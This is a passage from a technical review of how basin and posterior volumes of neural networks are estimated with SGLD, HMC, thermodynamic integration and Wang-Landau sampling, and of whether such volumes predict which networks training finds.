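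Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight, based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. In the larger models, they also ranked networks correctly over a wider range, which matters because most applications compare estimates. When its step size was too large, the RMSProp variant gave implausibly high values, which made the problem obvious.

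This is good evidence that local sampling can recover an exponent in a large model. But the step sizes could be checked against known exponents, which nobody has for a language model. In networks with up to about 10,000 weights, plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical minima but underestimated the exponent at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive variants overestimated it at typical minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. A comparison between two networks could therefore be misleading if one is more degenerate than the other.

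Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their exponent is always half the number of directions that lead out of the nearby set of minima, whereas in other models it can be smaller.

No theorem explains why the method works as well as it does. Standard convergence proofs for SGLD require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance, but the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient can grow faster than that. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses small steps near degenerate minima and finds that more degenerate points attract the chain, with a force that grows sharply near them. An estimate may therefore describe a more degenerate point near the anchor instead of the anchor.

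### Does volume scale with half the number of weights?

As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, λ is at most d/2 for a model with d weights, and learning-coefficient studies find that real networks stay below this limit. Yet the volumes that Scherlis and Belrose estimated grew with an exponent of about d/2, both for Pythia 31M and, at KL tolerances between 10^−5 and 10^−2 nats, for their image classifier.

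They suggest two explanations. The KL divergence may be less degenerate than the training loss, and their Gaussian prior may limit how much flat directions can contribute.

Neither is enough. Pythia 31M stores a separate list of 256 weights for each of about 50,000 possible input tokens, but the test text contained only 10,926 tokens. At least ten million of the model's 30.5 million weights therefore had no effect on the measured divergence, so the true exponent was at most about two-thirds of d/2. The prior doesn't change this bound. It makes an unused weight's contribution finite, but that contribution is the same at every tolerance, so it adds nothing to the exponent.

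The estimator is the most likely cause. For a quadratic cost, the radius along any fixed direction is proportional to the square root of the tolerance. The estimator raises this radius to the power d, which gives an exponent of d/2 even if only ten of a million principal directions have curvature and the true exponent is 5. The Gaussian prior has little effect on this exponent as long as the radius is short compared with the typical length of a draw from the prior. The measured slope is therefore weak evidence about the true exponent.

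Learning-coefficient estimates below d/2 don't prove degeneracy either. Suppose a loss is exactly quadratic, with curvatures spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−8 to 1. With a tether threshold of 10^−5, SGLD would give about five-eighths of d/2, even after an infinitely long run with tiny steps. Both methods undercount the flat directions, which raises the exponent in the random-direction method and lowers it in SGLD.

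### A reference posterior

To find out what a network's posterior looks like, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC at a scale impractical for ordinary use. Their main network was a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips and computed about 70,000 full-dataset gradients for each sample. They ran three chains and discarded the first 50 samples from each, which left 720 in total. The whole computation equaled more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

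They checked mixing with a statistic called R̂, which compares the spread of all chains pooled with the average spread within each chain. It is close to one if the chains cover the same range and larger if they are stuck in different places. For the predicted probabilities on test data, R̂ was below 1.1 in about 91 percent of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on a set of film reviews. For the weights, most R̂ values were small but some were very large, so the chains had clearly not mixed in weight space.

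Chains can mix well in function space but poorly in weight space, because many weight settings give the same predictions. For example, two chains may explore copies of a network that differ only in the order of their hidden units. A single chain also found networks with diverse predictions. In a two-dimensional slice through three of its samples, the samples appeared to lie on separate peaks, although the chain had travelled between them. A Gaussian around one peak would miss most of a region like the one the chain explored.

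The samples also provide a standard for judging methods that need less compute. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. For reference, it includes a comparison of one HMC chain with the other two. The last column is the total variation distance between the predicted probabilities, averaged over test images.

| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Same top answer as HMC (%) | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
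| HMC, one chain | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 |
| SGLD with momentum and a cyclical step size | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 |
| 50 separately trained networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 |
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 |

SGLD was almost as accurate as HMC, but its top answer differed from HMC's on 8.5 percent of images, while HMC chains differed from each other on 6 percent. On corrupted images, SGLD was 78.8 percent accurate and HMC was 70.9 percent accurate. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether a method samples the posterior correctly.

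Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that regions their HMC chains never reached could contain most of the posterior's mass. R̂ cannot detect this because it compares only the regions the chains visited.

### Cold posteriors

Even an accurate sampler can produce poor predictions if the posterior itself is a poor model. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) reported that Bayesian neural networks predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD unless the posterior was "cooled". Cooling raises the posterior to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below one, which concentrates it around its peaks. If the prior and likelihood were right, cooling should not improve predictions.

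Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the usual Gaussian prior was inadequate. Izmailov and colleagues found little support for this, since two other priors gave nearly the same accuracy on film reviews. On the same task, T = 1 gave better accuracy and likelihood than any other temperature they tried. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the benefit of lower temperatures largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the benefit disappeared. Augmented images carry extra information that the standard likelihood leaves out, and a lower temperature may partly compensate for this.

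Laurence Aitchison (2020) proposed a different explanation, that datasets such as CIFAR-10 contain only images whose labels people agreed on. If so, each label is stronger evidence than the standard likelihood implies. In both explanations, the cause is the likelihood rather than the sampling.

The learning coefficient estimator instead raises the temperature. With a million examples, its β of 1/log n corresponds to a likelihood temperature of about 14, so it samples networks with considerably higher loss than the ordinary posterior does. Its samples therefore cannot be used to judge how well the ordinary posterior predicts.

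### What survives poor mixing

A chain can predict accurately even if it mixes poorly in weight space. If separate regions contain networks that behave alike, a chain confined to one of them gives nearly the right average prediction. The same is true of other averages that vary little between regions. Estimating a local quantity such as the learning coefficient requires good mixing only around the anchor, although the flat directions can make even that difficult.

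The total mass of the unnormalized posterior, called the evidence, cannot be read directly from a Markov chain's samples, even if the chain mixes perfectly. Adding a constant to the loss changes the evidence but not the gradient, so the chain moves exactly as before.

We can estimate the relative mass of two separate regions from the share of time a chain spends in each, but only if the chain crosses between them many times. Suppose region A has 10^100 times the mass of region B and no chain ever crosses. Running one chain in each region and pooling equal numbers of samples gives an estimated ratio of one to one, which reflects only where the chains started. Similarly, chains started from an aligned model can show how nearby models behave on average, but not whether aligned models fill more of weight space than misaligned ones.

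Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating a volume from SGLD by thermodynamic integration, which adds up the average loss over a series of temperatures. These averages must be very accurate. The log-volume changes by λ nats each time nβ grows by a factor of e. If λ is ten million, a 1 percent error in the average excess loss shifts the result by 100,000 nats, or about 43,000 orders of magnitude, for every factor of e.

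## How statistical physics measures basins and counts states

Physicists often need the logarithm of a volume so small that random samples would never land in it, because entropy and free energy are logarithms of such volumes. Their methods split this measurement, which is impossible to make directly, into many easy ones. The methods have matched exact results on systems with tens of thousands of variables, but using one on a small neural network can take weeks.

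### A ladder of volumes

In 100 dimensions, a cube with sides of length 2 has 2^100 (about 10^30) times the volume of a cube with sides of length 1, so a random point in the larger cube almost never lands in the smaller one. But if the sides grow from 1 to 2 in 70 steps of about 1 percent, a random point in each new cube lands in the previous one about 37 percent of the time, which is easy to measure. Multiplying the 70 measured fractions gives the fraction of the largest cube's volume that the smallest fills. With 10,000 points per step, or 700,000 in total, the typical error is about 11 percent. Sampling the largest cube directly would take more than 10^30 points to reach the same accuracy.

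Thermodynamic integration uses the same idea with a continuous range of steps. *Direct determination of the size of basins of attraction of jammed solids* (Xu, Frenkel and Liu, 2011) describes a version for an irregular region around a centre.

1. Start a random walk at the centre and reject every move that leaves the region.
2. Attach an imaginary spring of stiffness k, which multiplies the probability of a point at distance u from the centre by exp(−ku²/2).
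3. Record the average of u²/2 at several values of k.
4. Integrate these averages from k = 0 up to a stiffness K at which the spring keeps the walk almost entirely clear of the boundary.

In n dimensions, the log-volume is

ln V = (n/2) ln(2π/K) + ln f + ∫₀^K ⟨u²/2⟩ₖ dk.

The first term is the known log-volume for the spring alone, which is a Gaussian integral. A fraction f of that Gaussian lies inside the region, and Xu and colleagues kept f above 90 percent. The integral adds back the volume that the spring suppressed.

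This method can find the long axes that random directions miss. In the earlier example of an ellipsoid with 500 half-widths of 1 and 500 of 10, suppose the edge is soft, so that a point's weight falls off as a Gaussian with those widths. An axis of width a then contributes ½/(k + 1/a²) to the average, and integrating this from k = 0 to K gives ½ ln(1 + Ka²). For large K, each long axis therefore adds ln 10 more than each short one, and together the long axes account for the full factor of 10^500. When the spring is weak, the walk must cover the whole length of the long axes, so slow mixing can still ruin the estimate.

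### Basins of jammed particles

Xu and colleagues tested the method on soft disks packed into a box. The disks repel each other when they overlap, and every stable packing is a local minimum of the total energy. The basin of attraction of a packing is the set of starting positions from which moving downhill in energy leads to that packing. If the starting positions are chosen uniformly at random, the chance of reaching a packing is its basin's share of the total volume.

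A basin of attraction contains the starting points that lead to a region of weight space with a given behaviour, while the region itself contains the networks that already behave that way. If training were exact steepest descent, the basin's prior probability would be the probability that training produces the behaviour, which is the quantity needed for forecasts about AI systems. Measuring it with the random walk would take a full training run for every step.

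For packings of 8 to 16 disks, with 16 to 32 coordinates, Xu and colleagues could check the volumes from thermodynamic integration by brute force. They started from up to 10^8 random arrangements and counted how often each packing appeared. The frequencies agreed closely with the volumes, although Xu's team compared only the first 1,000 packings for 14 and 16 disks.

Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2015), in *Turning intractable counting into sampling*, extended the method to systems of 24 to 128 spheres in three dimensions, with up to 381 coordinates. They ran several walks with different spring constants and let them swap positions, a technique called parallel tempering. A walk stuck in one part of the basin under a weak spring can then escape by swapping with a walk nearer the centre. They measured about 1,000 packings of each size, which took 10 to 300 hours per basin and about ten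 million processor hours in total.

Most of this time went into minimising the energy after every proposed move, to check that the walk was still in the same basin. Checking that a walk is still in a behavioural region would take only one evaluation of the cost function per move. But Pythia 31M has about 80,000 times as many dimensions as the largest of these packings.

The choice of minimiser also matters. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, compared popular optimisers with an accurate solver for steepest descent. With about 64 or more disks, the optimisers FIRE and L-BFGS almost never reached the right minimum. Both gave volumes that were too large for the basins measured, and the error grew with the number of particles. FIRE gives the particles momentum, which probably carries them over ridges from neighbouring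 basins. Suryadevara and colleagues say this criticism does not apply to very small systems, such as those of Xu and colleagues.

### Most of a basin can lie far from its centre

Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, studied a ring of 83 identical oscillators, each of which pulls its two neighbours towards its own phase (its position in the cycle). The ring can settle into many states, each with its own value of q, the number of times the phases wind around the circle. Earlier researchers had estimated the size of each state's basin from the distance to its edge, and concluded that size falls off as e^(−4|q|). Sampling random starting points instead gave e^(−kq²), where k is a constant.

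To find out why, Zhang and Strogatz measured how far they could move from each stable state in 1,000 random directions before leaving its basin. The distances were similar in every direction, which made the basins look compact and nearly round, but boxes of that size around all the stable states would together fill at most 10^−34 of the space. Nearly all the random starting points that led to a state were farther from it than these distances. Lines from a stable state also left its basin and later re-entered it. Zhang and Strogatz compare the basins to octopuses, with nearly all their volume in the tentacles. The random-direction method would have missed nearly all of that volume even if it had measured the basins' star domains exactly.

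*The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) proves that this picture holds for a modified ring. In the original ring, the pull between neighbours weakens once they are more than a quarter of a cycle apart, but in the modified ring it keeps growing up to half a cycle. With n oscillators, a typical point of a basin lies about 1.81√n from the centre, while a typical ray from the centre first leaves the basin at about (π/2)√(n/ln n). By these formulas, the first exit for a million oscillators is at only 23 percent of the typical distance.

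Packings have a similar structure. *Calculations of the Structure of Basin Volumes for Mechanically Stable Packings* (2011) found that parts of the basin far from its core determine how often a packing appears. In *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (2016), Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues measured how volume is distributed within the 93-dimensional basins of 32-sphere packings. The volumes they calculated with a second statistical method agreed very well with those from thermodynamic integration. At the distances that contain most of a disordered packing's basin, only about one random point in 10^30 lies inside the basin.

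Suryadevara and colleagues question the basin shapes in that study because of the optimiser it used. They list its results among those obtained with FIRE, but the study's paper describes a conjugate-gradient method, which also may not follow steepest descent. With their own accurate solver, Suryadevara and colleagues still found that basins have tentacles.

Zhang and Strogatz give a simple reason to expect tentacles in many systems. Together, the basins of attraction have to fill the space. If each basin fitted into a box 10 percent narrower than the space in every direction, filling a million-dimensional space would take at least 10^45,757 basins. A system with fewer stable states must have some basins that stretch farther. This argument doesn't apply directly to a low-loss region of weight space, which doesn't have to fill the space, but it is a good reason not to conclude that a region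 is small because escape distances are short.

Comparing two basins also doesn't reliably cancel the errors in local measurements. In *Basin-volume distributions in monodisperse particle packings and their role in memory formation*, Hagh, Liu and Nagel (2026) measured true volumes by counting how often random starts reached each packing. They approximated each basin by a box aligned with the eigenvectors of the Hessian and sized by the distance to the basin's edge along each eigenvector. For 89 spheres, the ratio of true volume to box volume varied by more than 160 orders of magnitude between basins of similar true volume.

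This is a serious problem for the argument that similar networks should have similar errors. However, part of the variation may come from the optimiser, because Hagh and colleagues used FIRE for systems of more than 64 particles. They compared it with steepest descent for 13 and 67 spheres and found nearly the same distribution of volumes, but the two methods sometimes led from the same starting point to different basins.

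### Counting states with a random walk

The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates a density of states instead of the volume around one point. For a network with N weights, each +1 or −1, the density of states g(A, Q) is the number of the 2^N weight settings that have training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Nearly all the networks visited by an ordinary random walk would perform at chance level. *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* (Wang and Landau, 2001) showed how to make a walk visit rare and common values equally often.

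1. Set the estimate of g to one for every pair of accuracies, set a factor f to e (about 2.718), and start an empty histogram of visits.
2. Propose a small change, such as flipping a few weights, and compute the new accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio exceeds one.
4. Multiply the estimate of g at the current accuracies by f and add one visit to the histogram.
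5. When the histogram is nearly flat, with every count at least 80 percent of the average, clear it and replace f with its square root.
6. Stop when f is very close to one.

Step 3 makes the walk avoid accuracies that are common according to the current estimate. If the estimate were exactly right, the larger number of networks at a common accuracy would cancel the lower chance of moving to each one, and the histogram would be flat. If the estimate is too low at some accuracy, the walk keeps returning there, and step 4 raises the estimate. As the factor shrinks, these corrections become finer.

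Wang and Landau tested the algorithm on the Ising model, a grid of magnets that each point up or down. On a 32 × 32 grid, the average relative error in log g was 0.035 percent, or about a quarter of a nat where log g is largest. On a grid of 65,536 magnets, they matched the exact free energy to within 0.0008 percent. A small binary network has a similar number of weights, but the energy of a magnet grid has a much simpler structure than the accuracy of a network.

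One walk may take too long to cover a wide range of accuracies, so replica exchange divides the range into overlapping windows and runs a separate walk in each. Occasionally, the method proposes swapping the networks of two walks in neighbouring windows, provided that both networks lie in the overlap. Swaps help a walk reach networks it would be unlikely to find by moving within its own window. Finally, researchers shift each window's estimate of log g up or down until the estimates match in the overlaps.

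Pakman and colleagues used this method on image classifiers with 75,958 to 151,862 binary weights. They ran four or six walks at once, each on its own graphics processor, and evaluated every proposed network on the training images and 10,000 test images. With 300 or 600 training images, a run took between 274 and 645 hours. The longest run needed 969 million steps per walk. Each step could easily take one second for a large language model with a long behavioural test. At that rate, 969 million steps would take about 31 years.

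They saved time by counting only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a 10-point window. This gives log g only up to an additive constant, so they can compare the number of networks at two test accuracies but can't calculate what share of all weight settings fits the training data. Many alignment claims would need only a comparison, so measuring it directly is an advantage over methods that have to estimate two absolute volumes and subtract them.

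A flat histogram does not prove the result is right, because it records accuracies, not positions in weight space. If two separate groups of networks span the same accuracies, a walk could produce a flat histogram from one group alone. The restriction to five training errors may make this more likely, since a walk cannot pass through poor networks to reach another group of good ones. Pakman and colleagues show four independent runs for one of their networks, which is a useful check, but all four could miss the same networks.

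### Average and typical volumes

A faster alternative to thermodynamic integration is to drive a system quickly from one state to another, repeat this many times, and average the exponential of minus the work done. In theory, this average gives the volume ratio exactly, but in practice it often fails. Christopher Jarzynski explains why in *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values*, using the example of a gas and a piston.

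Suppose the box holds 100 particles, and the piston moves out so fast that, in a typical run, the box doubles in length before any particle hits it. The work is zero, so each typical run contributes e^0 = 1 to the average. The true average is 2^100, about 10^30, and nearly all of it comes from runs in which about half the particles happen to start at twice the speed of the piston. An estimate based only on typical runs is therefore too low by 30 orders of magnitude, even though those runs all give the same value.

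More runs improve the estimate only if they include the rare runs that contribute most of the average. *An integral fluctuation theorem for systems with unidirectional transitions* (2014) reports simulations in which the exact average was 1. When rare runs contributed most of that average, estimates from up to 300 million runs were typically well below 1 and occasionally above it.

The same problem arises when researchers average volumes over several trained networks. Suppose 99 percent of training runs end in a region of volume 10^−1000 and 1 percent in a region of volume 10^−900. The average volume is about 10^−902, but the average exponent is −999. With 50 runs, there is a 60 percent chance that none ends in the larger region, in which case both averages give an exponent of −1000. The average exponent describes a typical trained network better, because 99 percent of the networks are in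 a region far smaller than the average volume.

Neither figure is the average over all basins, because random starts find large basins more often. Suppose half the packings in a sample have a basin volume of 1 and half have a volume of 10^−6. The small basins must then be a million times as numerous, and the average volume per basin is only about 2 × 10^−6. Martiniani and colleagues (2015) corrected for this bias to count packings. Because the smallest basins make up most of the count but hardly ever appear in a sample, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of log-volumes and applied the correction to the curve. The resulting count depends on how well the curve describes basins missing from the sample.

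The number of outcomes can therefore be a very poor guide to their probability. Hagh and colleagues ran two billion random starts for packings of 67 spheres and found more than ten million basins at least twice each. Those basins filled over 98 percent of the space. A random start would rarely reach any of the remaining packings, even if they were vastly more numerous.

### When algorithms find the rare solutions

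Even an exact count of good networks may not predict which ones an algorithm finds. The standard example is the binary perceptron, a single unit with N weights of +1 or −1 that must satisfy a condition on each of M random input patterns. In the symmetric version, the weighted sum of each pattern, divided by √N, must lie within a fixed interval, such as −1 to 1.

With 10,000 weights and 10,000 patterns of random +1s and −1s, a random weight setting satisfies each condition with probability 0.683. The expected number of solutions is therefore about (2 × 0.683)^10,000, or 10^1352. In a typical solution, flipping one weight shifts every sum by 0.02, which pushes about 71 sums out of the interval. The chance that a given flip breaks no conditions is about e^(−71). There are 10,000 possible flips, so the chance that a typical solution has another solution one flip away is about 10^−27.

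In *Origin of the Computational Hardness for Learning with Binary Synapses*, Huang and Kabashima (2014) used methods from statistical physics to show that typical solutions of the ordinary binary perceptron are isolated in this way. Simple algorithms often find solutions, even though isolated ones might be expected to be very hard to find. In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance in Neural Networks with Discrete Synapses*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) attributed this success to rare, dense clusters of solutions. In *Binary Perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved that when there are few patterns per weight, such a cluster exists and an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it with high probability.

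These clusters contain an exponentially small share of all solutions, so a solution chosen at random would almost never be in one, yet the algorithm tends to find them. Local volume predicts this better than total volume, because a solution in a dense cluster has many more solutions nearby than a typical solution does. The example is therefore evidence against using the total volume of a behaviour to predict training, but not against using local volume.

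The isolation result does not carry over directly to continuous weights. A binary weight can only jump between −1 and +1, but a continuous weight can change by an arbitrarily small amount, so a continuous solution that satisfies every condition with some margin always has other solutions around it. Real training data also has structure that random patterns lack. In the perceptron, an optimiser can reliably find solutions that are extremely rare by volume, but whether ordinary training does so has to be tested on ordinary networks.

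## Whether volume predicts what training finds

In the binary perceptron, algorithms reliably find solutions that a random draw would almost never produce. To see whether ordinary training does the same, researchers compare trained networks with randomly drawn ones that fit the same data. The two usually differ in test accuracy, so training does not simply sample in proportion to volume. But in some settings the difference is small, and volume predicts quite well which functions training finds.

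### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

The strong form of the volume hypothesis holds that training samples a network from the Bayesian posterior, so among regions with equal training loss, the chance of ending in one depends only on its prior probability. Scherlis and Belrose use a quadratic loss to show how this can fail. Under gradient descent with very small steps and no noise, a displacement from the minimum along a direction of curvature h shrinks as e^(−ht) over time t. By t = 5, the spread of the weights has shrunk about 150 times more along a direction of curvature 2 than along one of curvature 1. In a posterior dominated by the data, the two spreads would differ only by a factor of √2.

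This may not matter if it affects only where the weights settle within a region of similar networks. The weak form of the hypothesis therefore compares whole regions and holds that the odds of training ending in one or the other roughly follow their volumes. For two regions A and B, the log odds are the sum of the volume and density terms introduced earlier:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] + log [f(A)/f(B)].

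Here f(A) is the average factor by which training has changed the probability density in A. Even a perfect volume estimate gives only the μ₀ term. The density term contains all the effects of the optimiser, including those of learning rate, batch size and the route from the initial weights.

Scherlis and Belrose also propose a more cautious claim, that the volume term is still larger than the density term at the end of training. If so, volume predicts which of two regions training favours, but gives little indication of how strongly. For example, if region A has a million times the volume of region B, the density ratio could be anything between a millionth and a million, so the odds in favour of A could be anywhere between even and 10^12 to one.

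Training runs can test the direction of a prediction based on volume more easily than its size. A thousand runs cannot distinguish odds of 10^10 from odds of 10^10,000, because either way every run would end in the larger region. But if most runs end in the smaller region, volume alone has failed as a predictor.

### Comparing training with a Gaussian process

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the strong form by counting functions in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd digits, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They repeated the training a million times from different initial weights and recorded how each network labelled the same 100 test images. Networks that labelled all 100 identically counted as the same function, so there were about 10^30 possible functions.

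They then used a Gaussian process to estimate how often random weights would produce each function, given that the weights fit the training data. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, a randomly initialised network's outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Conditioning this distribution on the training labels takes only linear algebra if we treat the labels as numerical targets with Gaussian noise. Mingard and colleagues drew a million functions from the conditioned distribution.

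The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. Each function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process.

The agreement is impressive, but it involves fewer independent facts than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues show that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so multiplying the probabilities for single images predicts the probability of a whole set of labels well. Most of the images are easy, so two methods that often misclassify the same few digits will agree about most of the common functions, even if they reach different parts of weight space.

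The Gaussian process may also approximate the posterior poorly. It assumes infinite width, and a small mismatch with a real network could matter more after conditioning on 10,000 labels, because only a tiny part of the prior fits them. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, requires a further approximation called expectation propagation, which tends to underestimate probabilities. Mingard and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the estimates to sum to one, by a factor of 3.59 for the digit network and about 115,000 for a model of film reviews. They conclude that the approximation is reasonably accurate for relative probabilities and less accurate for absolute ones. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of functions, so the correlation is more trustworthy than the agreement in absolute probabilities.

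The match was much worse when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20 percent of the training labels. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3 percent of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3 percent of the trained networks'. Average test error was 5.8 percent for the Gaussian process and 13.4 percent for the trained networks. Corrupting labels reduces the differences in volume between functions, and they suggest that volume predicts training well only when those differences are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects the optimiser.

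Training settings had a clear effect even with clean labels. With Adam, the test error was 1.13 percent at a batch size of 32 and 2.67 percent at 512. The Bayesian posterior does not depend on batch size, so this difference comes from the density term. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order, which is fair if the question is why networks generalise at all. But these effects could determine which of two similar behaviours training produces.

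### Guessing weights at random

A more direct test, called guess-and-check, avoids the Gaussian process by drawing random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found that, with few training examples, these networks were about as accurate on test data as networks trained with SGD. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

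*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced this result to a poor starting point for SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then almost vanish and SGD practically stops.

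Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 small image classifiers with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check, all of which correctly sorted 16 training images into zeros and sevens. With the original initialisation, average test accuracy was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guess-and-check. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3 percent. Guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of these rectifier networks does not change their classifications.

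They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Properly initialised SGD tended to place the boundary between the two classes farther from the data, which may explain the improvement.

This is strong evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis. It doesn't depend on a volume estimator, because the guessed networks are a random sample from the prior restricted to networks that fit the data. The density term must therefore favour networks that generalise better, at least on these tasks.

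Guess-and-check is feasible only with small training sets. A random labelling matches n two-way labels with probability 2^(−n), which is about one in four billion for 32 examples, the largest number that Peleg and Hein used. For 600 images in ten classes, the probability is one in 10^600. Guess-and-check therefore cannot show whether SGD's advantage persists with realistic amounts of data.

It is also unclear how the advantage depends on network size. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the networks helped SGD but left guess-and-check roughly unchanged, while adding layers made guess-and-check worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of neural networks, guess-and-check instead gets worse with width and better with depth. A result about volume in one architecture may therefore not carry over to another.

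### Counting networks with density-of-states methods

Density-of-states methods can handle training sets too large for guess-and-check. An early example is Zhang (2022), *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, which applied the Wang-Landau algorithm to a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Among networks with no training errors, those occupying the most volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with network depth.

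Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended the approach to four tasks. Their variant moves the weights by simulated molecular dynamics and estimates how much volume corresponds to each combination of training and test performance. At low training loss, the largest volume generally corresponded to test performance as good as SGD's or better. They call this the high-entropy advantage, since entropy is the logarithm of volume. The published version (2026) also reports that the advantage was stronger in narrower networks and disappeared in one task at a width of 1,000.

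These results support the claim that networks that generalise well fill most of the low-loss volume. But they count against the claim that training samples networks in proportion to volume, because if typical low-loss networks outperform those that SGD finds, SGD is missing most of that volume. Peleg and Hein's results and the high-entropy advantage both contradict this strong form, although the optimiser improves generalisation in the first case and worsens it in the second.

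Grokking is a clearer example of training not finding what volume predicts. The network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) compares this to a liquid that cools so quickly that it becomes trapped as a glass. The paper finds a particularly large high-entropy advantage in these tasks, yet ordinary optimisers first get stuck in networks that don't generalise. The prediction from volume is therefore wrong for much of the training run, though it may eventually come true.

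Trained networks can also differ from networks sampled by volume when both do equally well on a test. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled by volume with networks trained by AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on modular arithmetic. Both groups generalised well at first. After both groups memorised new, noisy data, the networks sampled by volume kept about 95 percent accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75 percent. Comparing only test accuracy would not reveal this part of the density term.

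### Does the gap close with more data?

Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings by varying the size of the training set. They used the Wang-Landau method to count networks with binary weights and no training errors at each level of test accuracy. The accuracy with the highest count is what random sampling would typically give. They compared this accuracy with that of gradient descent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The table shows their results for the base model, with gradient descent using the whole training set at each step. The last column is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

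| Dataset and training images | Random sampling (%) | Gradient descent (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

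They ran 12 such series, covering three architectures, two datasets, and gradient descent with and without small batches. In all 12, the gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30, but in four it widened between 300 and 600. Three of these increases were about one point or less, and the fourth was from 8.3 to 12.6 points, for the deeper model on MNIST. That model's accuracy varied by several points between training runs, so the increase may be noise.

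Pakman and colleagues take the overall trend to mean that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. Mingard and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With 1,000 training images, the test error was 2.68 percent for the optimiser Adagrad and 5.29 percent for the Gaussian process. With 10,000 images, the errors were 1.14 and 1.61 percent.

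But a shrinking gap in accuracy is weak evidence that training follows volume, because any two methods that approach perfect accuracy also approach each other in accuracy. Measured by the ratio of error rates, gradient descent's advantage on MNIST grew with more data for the architecture in the table, and it was larger at 600 images than at 30 for the other two. On Fashion-MNIST, the advantage shrank for all three architectures.

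Pakman and colleagues also describe a general reason to expect random sampling to improve with more training examples. Suppose random weights produce the correct function with probability p. Guess-and-check then needs at most about 1/p tries on average, so it effectively chooses among about 1/p functions. By a standard bound, a learner with that many candidates needs roughly ln(1/p)/ε examples to bring its error below ε. If p is 10^−100, about 2,300 examples are enough for an error of 10 percent. This argument explains why randomly drawn networks can generalise, but it would hold however SGD behaved.

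The density term could grow even as the accuracy gap shrinks. As the training set grew, the counts concentrated more sharply around the most common accuracy, so networks a few points above it became relatively rarer. On MNIST with 600 images, the base model trained by gradient descent was 13.5 points above the most common accuracy. This is outside the 10-point window in which Pakman and colleagues counted networks, so their results don't show how rare such networks are.

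Dataset size also cannot fully explain why the studies conflict. Pakman and colleagues describe Yang and colleagues' experiments as having many samples, but the training sets included one of 40 data points and one of 250 MNIST images. Forty data points may be plenty for a simple task, but Pakman and colleagues still found gradient descent ahead by 6 to 17 points with 300 MNIST images. Other possible causes include network width and the use of binary weights.

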